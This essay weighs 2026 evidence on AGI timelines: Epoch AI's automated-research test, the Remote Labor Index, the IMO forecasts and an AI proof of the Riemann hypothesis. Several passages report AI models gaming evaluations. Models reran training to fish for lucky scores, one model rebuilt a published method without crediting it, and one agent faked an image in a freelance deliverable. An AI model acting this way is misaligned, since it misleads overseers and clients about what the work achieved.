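A failed test needs the same scrutiny as a success. A leaked answer can inflate a result, and a poor set-up can hide an ability by leaving the system without the tools, time or instructions to use it. Failures also go out of date, because they only describe the models tested at the time, whereas a success still shows that an AI system has done the task.

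Two sets of findings from 2026 show how much these questions matter. In one, AI failed at what may be the most important ability, and in the other it improved very quickly at ordinary paid work.

### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models can carry out a whole research project on their own. The test was based on a recent paper by human researchers that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent their own technique that beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI measured success as a share of the improvement SDPO had achieved.

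On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). People would therefore have to check all of a model's research before using it, and by Amdahl's law the time spent checking limits how much time the models can save.

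The most useful part of the study came about almost by accident, because companies released newer models before Epoch AI finished it, and these had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, and nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. So a lack of original ideas can't be the whole problem, because the models also struggled to implement an existing good idea.

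The test does very well on the first three criteria. AI research is a likely bottleneck, and progress on it would speed up work on other bottlenecks. The task was also a whole project, and the two main models couldn't have memorized the answer. The test's weakness is that it compared AI with one human success. People publish the methods that work, and most human researchers with the same brief and budget might have fallen short of SDPO too.

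Other evidence is mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers behind those questions rejected both results. By contrast, Anthropic reported in August that AI agents had looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in a model. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Those agents could check their progress against safety benchmarks, but the agents in Epoch AI's test also had scores to aim at, so quick feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. The safety problems may have had more easy improvements left.

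### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private so that the answers couldn't leak into training data.

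In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Nearly 18% of the AI submissions had problems like corrupted or unusable files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. On 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score amounts to 99 successes, up from 6 for the best agent thirteen months earlier.

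Percentages make the early progress look slow, because the first few points are as hard to gain as the last few. The odds of success rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase, which means they doubled about every 2.7 months. If that rate continued, the best model would succeed on 90% of the projects by around September 2027. Progress may slow, though, because the remaining projects could be the hardest for AI.

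The rise reflects both better models and more generous test conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than thirty professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Even $150 is less than the $200 that the median project had cost, so a client could sensibly pay for it.

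Human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and the actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating the software for the same reasons that AI workers are.

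The same analysis found that projects that had taken people longer were no harder for AI. Current models could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs like transcribing music or playtesting a fast video game. This makes it harder to place AGI on METR's time-horizon chart, because the length of a job isn't what limits AI in this kind of work.

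A score of 100% also wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on the index rise, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do a whole job. Clients still hire human freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found demand shifting between kinds of work, and larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI.

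### Weighing the two findings

Although Epoch AI's test is closer to the bottleneck, its result should move our forecaster less than that suggests, because it was to be expected on both paths in the 2025 essay. On the slow path, AI doesn't produce the new ideas that progress needs. The fast path also includes a period in which AI is superhuman at well-defined mathematics and coding problems but research is still limited by human creativity.

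The slow and fast paths differ sharply on freelance work. On the slow path, agents give mostly poor results, especially on problems that take people more than a few hours, and people are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. On the fast path, agents become truly useful in 2026.

Say she gives a 40% chance of a Remote Labor Index score above 40% by the end of 2026 on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow path, a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the fast path. For the research test, she might give models an 80% chance of failing on the fast path and 97% on the slow one, a ratio of about 0.82. If she started with even odds, multiplying the two ratios means she should now favor the fast path by about 3.3 to 1. She is choosing these numbers after seeing the results, which makes them less trustworthy, but the first ratio would have to be much smaller to reverse the conclusion.

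A later version of the research test could count for far more. If a model invents a technique as good as SDPO in 2027, that would be strong evidence for a short timeline, because hardly anyone who expects slow progress thinks it will happen that soon. If models are still near 15% at the end of 2028, that failure will be much more informative than the one in October 2026, which even an optimist could have expected.

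### Lists of indicators

The 2025 essay was an attempt to choose such evidence in advance. Its author defined AGI as AI that can replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity, and had trouble imagining it in less than four years even on the fast path. If the world was on that path, many of the indicators should have shown major progress in 2025, and more or less all of them in 2026. This is where five of them stood by late 2026:

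| Indicator | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's top tier |
| Work that doesn't fit into a tidy chat session | Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of freelance projects |
| Tasks without clear right answers | Clear progress, but still short of professional standards |
| Learning from experience | The first models to improve substantially with practice at a board game |
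| A breakthrough each year as big as reasoning models | Nobody has an agreed way to tell |

The third row rests partly on *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. In February, a colleague of theirs tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, but Hong found in November that newer models still didn't meet the standard for an employee.

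The evidence for the fourth row comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were the first models to get substantially better over ten playthroughs of a board game. Ou had thought that continuous learning would probably take a major breakthrough, so this result deserves more weight than another record in mathematics. But improving over ten games is much less than getting better at a job over a year.

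Because the indicator in the last row is vague, an optimist will find a breakthrough every year, a skeptic will never find one, and neither will ever have to change their forecast. The author also thought that people outside the leading companies might not be able to see the most important indicator, how much AI speeds up AI research. That was largely true until METR's researchers gained access to one of those companies.

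Epoch AI has since proposed a more detailed list for AI research alone, modeled on the US government's database of what workers in each occupation do. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could use it to track the share of tasks that AI has automated.

That share isn't proportional to how much AI speeds up research. Suppose research consisted of sixty tasks that each took the same amount of time, and AI did a task instantly once it had mastered it. Research would go twice as fast when AI had mastered thirty tasks, four times as fast at forty-five, and twenty times as fast at fifty-seven. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks, so a forecaster should pay most attention to the tasks with the lowest ratings.

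## What did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad show about updates stated in advance?

Our forecaster picked her likelihood ratios for the freelance and research tests after she had seen the scores. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, tried stating his update in advance. In February 2022 he published a prediction about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high school students, and said how far he would change his mind if it proved wrong.

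IMO contestants take a four-and-a-half-hour exam on each of two days. Each exam has three problems that require full proofs. Judges award up to 7 points per problem, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, which usually takes five complete solutions, though four were enough in three of the ten years before 2025. Problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are normally the hardest.

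### What Christiano wrote down

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, within the contestants' time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, so both men thought it probably wouldn't happen. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He would have liked to pick that problem after seeing each year's exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those cases, problem 3 would count instead.

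If AI did win gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought he might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, from 30% to 50%. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the likelihood ratios he had in mind:

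transformative AI by 2040: (40/60) / (25/75) = 2

hard takeoff: (50/50) / (30/70) = 2.3

So he thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Given his overall 8% chance of gold, this implies a 12.8% chance in the first case and 6.4% in the second. Gold would have surprised him by 3.6 bits but given him only one bit of evidence about whether transformative AI would arrive by 2040.

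He didn't say what his probability would be if no AI won gold, but we can work it out, because his possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely he thought each outcome was, have to average 25%. Four years without an AI gold should have lowered his probability to 23.7%.

### One bit of credit

Christiano also worked out how much credit each of them should get as a forecaster. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so Yudkowsky would gain a factor of 2, or one bit, if there was a gold. Christiano had given 92% to no gold and Yudkowsky 84%, so Christiano would gain a factor of about 1.1, or roughly an eighth of a bit, if there was none. Christiano would need to win about eight bets like this to make up for losing one, which is fair because he expected to win more than nine times out of ten.

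This factor of 2 compares two forecasters and doesn't depend on the subject of their bet, so it is unrelated to the factor for transformative AI.

At first Christiano said the bit meant that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader objected that this was "far too strong", since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. A factor of 2 would raise a reader's trust in Yudkowsky from 50% to 67%, while a factor of 1.05 would raise it to only 51%. Christiano largely conceded and moved the claim to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas readers want to know whose picture of AI is right. That seems correct, because a forecaster can have a good picture of AI and still misjudge how hard Olympiad problems are.

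Yudkowsky also lost potential credit by answering "at least 16%", because Christiano counted it as exactly 16%. Under the same scoring, a reader who posted an estimate of 30% stood to gain 1.9 bits on Christiano if an AI won gold and lose 0.4 if none did.

### What a gold would leave open

Christiano's post also lists what he would not conclude from a gold medal. He saw the bet mostly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it would reveal much about the nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. He also didn't think it would test trend extrapolation, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden success there wouldn't show that fields with more investment also make sudden jumps.

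That last item is hard to reconcile with his plan to raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. The two are consistent only if a takeoff depends on abilities that few people have worked on, which was easier to believe in 2022 than it is now.

He also said that a bronze or silver medal would not change his forecast. If AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction", though he never quantified the difference.

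The silver came in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system built to write formal proofs, solved four of the six problems with help from a separate geometry program. It took days rather than hours. One of the four was problem 6, which almost no contestant had solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule problem 3 was the one that counted, and AlphaProof had not solved it. Without the rule, people could have argued about whether the event he had given a 4% chance had happened.

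### Epoch AI's forecast

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025) published its researcher Greg Burnham's forecast of what each possible result would mean. He warned that medals are "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do. If the problems happened to be easy for AI but hard for people, an AI could win gold without any new ability.

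He wanted to see creativity, meaning a solution that needed a new idea rather than the patient use of known ones. AlphaProof hadn't shown it in 2024, when it solved problem 6 with a long, tedious analysis of separate cases, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide.

| Possible result in 2025 | Burnham's probability | What he would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Probably nothing new |
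| AlphaProof shows creativity | 5% | A new mathematical ability |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Steady improvement at writing proofs |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | At least a leap in proof writing |

Any five of the six problems must include problem 3 or problem 6, so Burnham had given a language model at most a 5% chance of solving five.

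### Five out of six

OpenAI announced on July 19 that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of Gemini two days later. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints the statement in which the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs. Neither model used tools or the internet, and both kept to the contestants' time limits.

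The result surprised people who were well placed to predict it. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had once thought gold "really unlikely in 2025".

Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. He also pointed out that a team of students would do much better if its leader could submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw when all six failed. Christiano had dealt with part of this problem before the contest, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. He wrote that, in judging the bet, he would not let a company make a hundred separate attempts and report the best, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's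 own grading if it looked defensible.

### "We didn't learn much"

In August, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is very easy by Olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | What the language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
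| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the obvious route, as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the obvious route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the obvious route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed to find even the right answer |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. The 2025 contest had only one, which was among just three problems since 2000 that Chen had rated brutal. The other five were all rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. The contest therefore showed that the ability of language models lay between 25 and 50. People already knew most of this, because Google had announced in May that Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before.

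Models already available to the public weren't far behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in the best of four runs and came close on two other problems, although each run involved choosing among 32 drafts.

Burnham did find one real advance. With a single submission per problem, the two companies' models produced five proofs without a logical gap. A computer can't check a proof written in ordinary language, but experts agree about what makes one valid. He argued that if models can learn to meet that kind of standard, the skill should matter in many fields besides mathematics. In July he had thought that a language model's medal would be useful to mathematicians and "not clearly more", so he valued this part of the result more than he had planned to.

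In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter disputed the wider lesson. The commenter argued that mathematical proofs are a poor example of work that is hard to check, since someone can always translate them into a formal language and check them with a program. Success with proofs might then be only weak evidence of how well a model would handle messy real-world work.

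### The 5% event that didn't count

Burnham had given a 5% chance to a result that he said would mean at least a leap in proof writing. A few weeks after the result arrived, he concluded that it revealed little. It is reasonable to suspect him of explaining away a failed forecast.

His defense is that problem 3 was unusually easy. The contestants' scores, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, support this. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years. He pointed this out on the day of OpenAI's announcement and admitted that he hadn't expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

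Some invented numbers show how much the detail matters. Suppose our forecaster gives a 2% chance that language models have become creative enough for hard Olympiad problems. If they have, she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will solve problem 3 or 6. If they haven't, they can do it only when problem 3 happens to be easy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion put the chance of such an easy problem 3 at 8%, and she gives uncreative models an even chance of solving one. Her overall probability is then:

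0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × (8% × 0.5) = 5.1%

This is almost exactly Burnham's figure. If she hears only that a model solved "problem 3 or 6", her probability that models have become creative rises from 2% to 23%. Then she learns that problem 3 was easy and that the models failed on problem 6. Creative models would solve an easy problem 3 perhaps 90% of the time, and uncreative ones 50%. Creative models would fail on a very hard problem 6 perhaps 70% of the time, and uncreative ones 99%. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.3, which raises her original 2% to 2.5%.

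So Burnham's verdict on creativity holds up. His forecast was flawed because he used a problem's position on the exam as a proxy for its difficulty. The chance of a lucky set of problems could account for most of the 5%, and the 2025 exam had such a set.

Christiano had run into the same trouble in 2022, when a reader warned him that the IMO's organizers don't choose problems to be hard for machines, and that the supposed hardest problem might have a one-line computer proof. Christiano estimated a 10% chance that the hardest slot would have a problem of that kind in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. He noticed that this route alone had a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had given to the whole event.

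### Writing a better milestone

Burnham could have specified a problem that Chen rated at 35 or above, or one that fewer than 5% of contestants solved. The 2025 models would have failed either test, and his forecast would have agreed with his verdict. One of Christiano's ideas was to ask someone who hadn't yet seen the machine's results which problem looked hardest for a machine. This still relies on expert judgment but makes it harder to adjust that judgment to fit the outcome.

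However, a stricter rule can make a failure uninformative. In 2025, a threshold of 35 would have left a single problem that was far beyond every existing system, so our forecaster would have learned almost nothing from a failure. She should decide beforehand what she'll do if the test turns out too easy or too hard to be informative, because afterwards she will know which answer suits her.

Many people were struck most that the gold went to language models that, according to OpenAI, succeeded because of general-purpose training methods. Neither Christiano's nor Burnham's forecast covered this. Christiano's main worry in 2022 had been that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in an easy year, and his terms did not distinguish between kinds of AI. Burnham did distinguish between them, but he expected AlphaProof to win the gold. Mowshowitz thought the medal mattered much less than how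 OpenAI had won it. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that nobody outside the company had yet seen direct evidence that the model was more general.

### Was Christiano's larger update still due?

By his own terms, he didn't have to make the full move from 25% to 40%. AI won gold in one of the four years and didn't solve the hardest problem, so the "somewhat more limited" clause applied. He had given 8% to gold and only 4% to the hardest problem, so at least half of his probability of gold lay in cases where the hardest problem went unsolved. He therefore thought the kind of win that called for the full move was no more likely than the kind that happened.

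If we shrink his likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.5, a guess at what "somewhat" means, 25% becomes 33%.

Part of even that update should have happened before July 2025. The Manifold market stood at 45% shortly before the contest. Suppose Christiano had agreed with it, and that earlier news affected his forecast only by making gold more likely. Under his original terms, he should already have been at:

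0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7% = 31%

The gold medal would then have added the last nine points. An update stated in advance is the total change in the forecast from the time it is stated until the result is known, so a forecaster who waits for the announcement before changing the forecast at all updates too late.

Christiano's starting point had also moved. In the autumn 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarized Christiano's timelines as 40% by 2040 and 15% by 2030. If that refers to the same event as his 2022 forecast, he was already at 40% almost two years before the gold medal. This is a good reason to write down a likelihood ratio instead of a pair of percentages. A promise to "go to 40%" gives someone already at 40% no update to make, but a ratio of 1.5 would still take them to 50%. Christiano would have to leave out any part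 of the evidence he had already updated on.

There is also a case for a larger update, because a general language model that learns to write proofs is better evidence about AGI than the specialized theorem prover Christiano had worried about. The same methods might bring other missing abilities closer. Before the contest, he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Later events also suggest that the gold was an early sign of fast progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the gold immensely impressive but thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, sixteen months later.

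A ratio of around 1.5 seems about right for the gold as it happened, below Christiano's 2 because the exam was easy, but above 1 because the winning models were general.

Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet, and the Manifold question resolved to yes. Neither man seems to have published how far the result moved his forecasts. One commenter on the original post wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Christiano had listed what he thought a gold would and wouldn't mean. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI transforms everything, but the two never managed to turn any of them into a second bet.

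## How far should the proof of the Riemann hypothesis move a forecast?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the Olympiad gold. The hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers thin out. Near a number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), so near one million it's about one in fourteen. Adding up those chances gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any limit. Below one million, the estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 129. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which here is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann's own version, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on the line with real part 1/2, apart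 from some trivial ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an unreleased Claude model. He released it without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In the statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge says he had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together. He says he steered Claude towards a similar setting for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with a related OpenAI result on October 6 and ends on November 16.

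Alpöge first said that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many people repeated the figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and he bets most of them are unnecessary.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked four things within a day. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not an easier one. Several programs then checked the raw proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument. The last check matters because,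 as Aaronson points out, bugs in Lean have in the past let through proofs that 0 = 1, and an AI could exploit such a bug.

A forecaster of AGI wants to know what AI can do, and AI has helped to find a correct argument that no one had found in 167 years. Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. One expert told the writer of Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that Alpöge's summary "reads like it was written by an insane person". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. The forecaster doesn't need to settle whether they are right.

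### What forecasters expected

Days before the announcement, Metaculus's central estimate for a solution was 2035. About a month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Williams also cites wave 13 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and OpenAI had solved another in September.

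A year earlier, the median forecast among 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was already a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040.

A 10% event has 3.3 bits of surprise, about the same as the profit at the ten shops. The superforecasters' chance for Riemann alone must have been lower, since their 10% covered every unsolved problem on the list. Mowshowitz also reprints an exchange in which a Claude model gave the proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window, which would be 11 bits, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". In a later review of its mistakes, the model listed not considering why someone was asking as the biggest. People often ask about an event because they have heard it may already have happened.

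The Metaculus date makes the proof look more surprising than it was. The site's estimate was still in the 2040s in July, and Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date. If 45 of 100 forecasters have moved from 2042 to 2030, and the other 55 haven't looked at the question since July, the median is still 2042. He assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

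In the model of pace and difficulty, with a correlation of 0.3 between the theorem's difficulty and AGI's, a nine-year surprise moved our forecaster's AGI date by 3.5 years. If people who were paying attention really expected a proof in about 2031, the surprise is five years, and the date moves by 1.9 years instead.

### Who named it, and when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for a large update because the Riemann hypothesis was "the singular math result" that people had named in advance as the warning sign "over the last three decades".

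The examples that he and others have pointed to are more recent than that, and more mixed:

| Year | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis |
| 2019 | Scott Alexander, blogger | Wrote about an AI that could settle P versus NP, a different problem |
| 2024 | Andrew Sutherland, mathematician | Said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis |
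| 2024 | Yudkowsky | Named solving Riemann as a dangerous threshold |

Bostrom's story is about an AI that pursues one aim above everything else. He chose the proof because he needed a goal hard enough to use up any amount of computing power, and he wasn't offering it as a sign of anything. Häggström had meant to cite Alexander as someone who named the Riemann hypothesis early, but found that he had misremembered. Yudkowsky's earlier post, which Snider links, dates from December 2024, judging by its identification number.

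So the clear warnings in this record go back about two years. That is still long enough to answer the charge that somebody chose the problem after seeing the result, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for that. He may also be right that people named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other problem, but he gives no count.

No one on record said how far a proof should move a forecast, though Paul Christiano did attach percentages to the Olympiad bet. Sutherland went on to say that if AI proved the hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems", which suggests that he expected such an AI to be very capable at nearly everything. Douglas Hofstadter had expected the same of a champion chess program. People can identify a warning sign early and still be wrong about what it warns of. In the month of the proof, Anthropic's best released model still failed on more than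 half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### From mathematics to AI research

Yudkowsky and Häggström both make an argument that doesn't depend on who named which milestone. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to AI research. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Nobody can build a bomb with that uranium, but the same process line could go on to make weapons-grade material.

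Häggström thinks the best AI systems may be good enough at AI research to start improving themselves "within months". The proof's effect on his profession frightens him less than what it implies about how soon somebody will build an AI that people can't control.

Williams grants that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that goes into better AI models, but he thinks the intelligence it took may not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If he's right, the proof could still bring forward the forecast for when AI speeds up AI research, while providing little evidence about the many other things AGI has to do, any of which could be the last that AI learns to do.

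Another reason for caution about Häggström's inference is that by November 2026 forecasters had some direct evidence of AI's ability at research. Epoch AI had watched models fail to invent a good training method, and METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. AI's ability at mathematics is a useful stand-in when a forecaster has no such evidence, but it is less informative once she has taken these findings into account, just as a student's grades matter less to an employer who has watched her work for a year.

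In September, after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him to introduce the question of whether mathematics will survive. The comparison isn't a very good one, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, can also write software. A forecaster therefore shouldn't take much reassurance from how little followed from Deep Blue.

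### What was left to learn by November

The proof came at the end of an extraordinary six months.

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May 20 | OpenAI's model disproves the unit distance conjecture |
| August | Claude tries the Riemann hypothesis, fails, and finds a new result about the zeta function's zeros |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces a solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem about fluids |
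| October 6 | OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once, including a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis |
| November 20 | Alpöge releases the Riemann proof, and he and Buckmaster announce a stronger Navier–Stokes result |

The August episode shows how hard the proof was to foresee, even shortly beforehand. Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude raised a known lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as not expecting the techniques to lead to a proof. That may have been true of those techniques, since the November argument came from a different line of work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest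 problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago" three months before Claude and Alpöge solved it.

The weak form of the hypothesis, proved in October, should have caused more alarm than it did. It puts every zero within 3/8 of the line where Riemann conjectured they all lie. There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The weak form limits the error in estimating that count to very roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹². Despite this gap, Aaronson writes that the weak form already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the October proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". On the evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone at dinner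 asked Aaronson whether the full hypothesis would take AI several more years, and he told them not to be sure of such things anymore.

Suppose that in April our forecaster gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. She thought AI had a 40% chance of becoming superhuman at mathematics during 2026 if AGI was that close, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Learning for certain that this had happened would raise her forecast from 30% to 63%, and learning that it hadn't would lower it to 22%.

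By the end of October she is 90% sure that it has. Her forecast should then already stand at:

0.9 × 63% + 0.1 × 22% = 59%

The Riemann proof removes the last of her doubt and raises her forecast by four points. Someone who had ignored AI since April would move from 30% to 63% on hearing the news, and would probably attribute the whole change to the proof, even though earlier developments had already justified seven-eighths of it.

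This calculation is incomplete because it treats the proof only as one more sign that AI is superhuman at mathematics. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need "a new type of mathematics", or a link between fields that nobody had connected before. If Claude did create new mathematics, the proof is evidence of an ability that AI research also needs and few people thought AI had.

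Nobody knows yet how far the proof should move a forecast. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's announcements by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. Alpöge says there were simple new ideas in the simplified setting, and that the full argument used far more existing mathematics than he had imagined. If our forecaster thinks experts are equally likely to find a deep new idea of Claude's or a vast assembly of known ones, she might plan to raise her forecast from 63% to 70% in the first case and lower it to 56% in the second. She shouldn't go to 70% now and then raise her forecast again when the experts report.

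### How much was Alpöge's doing?

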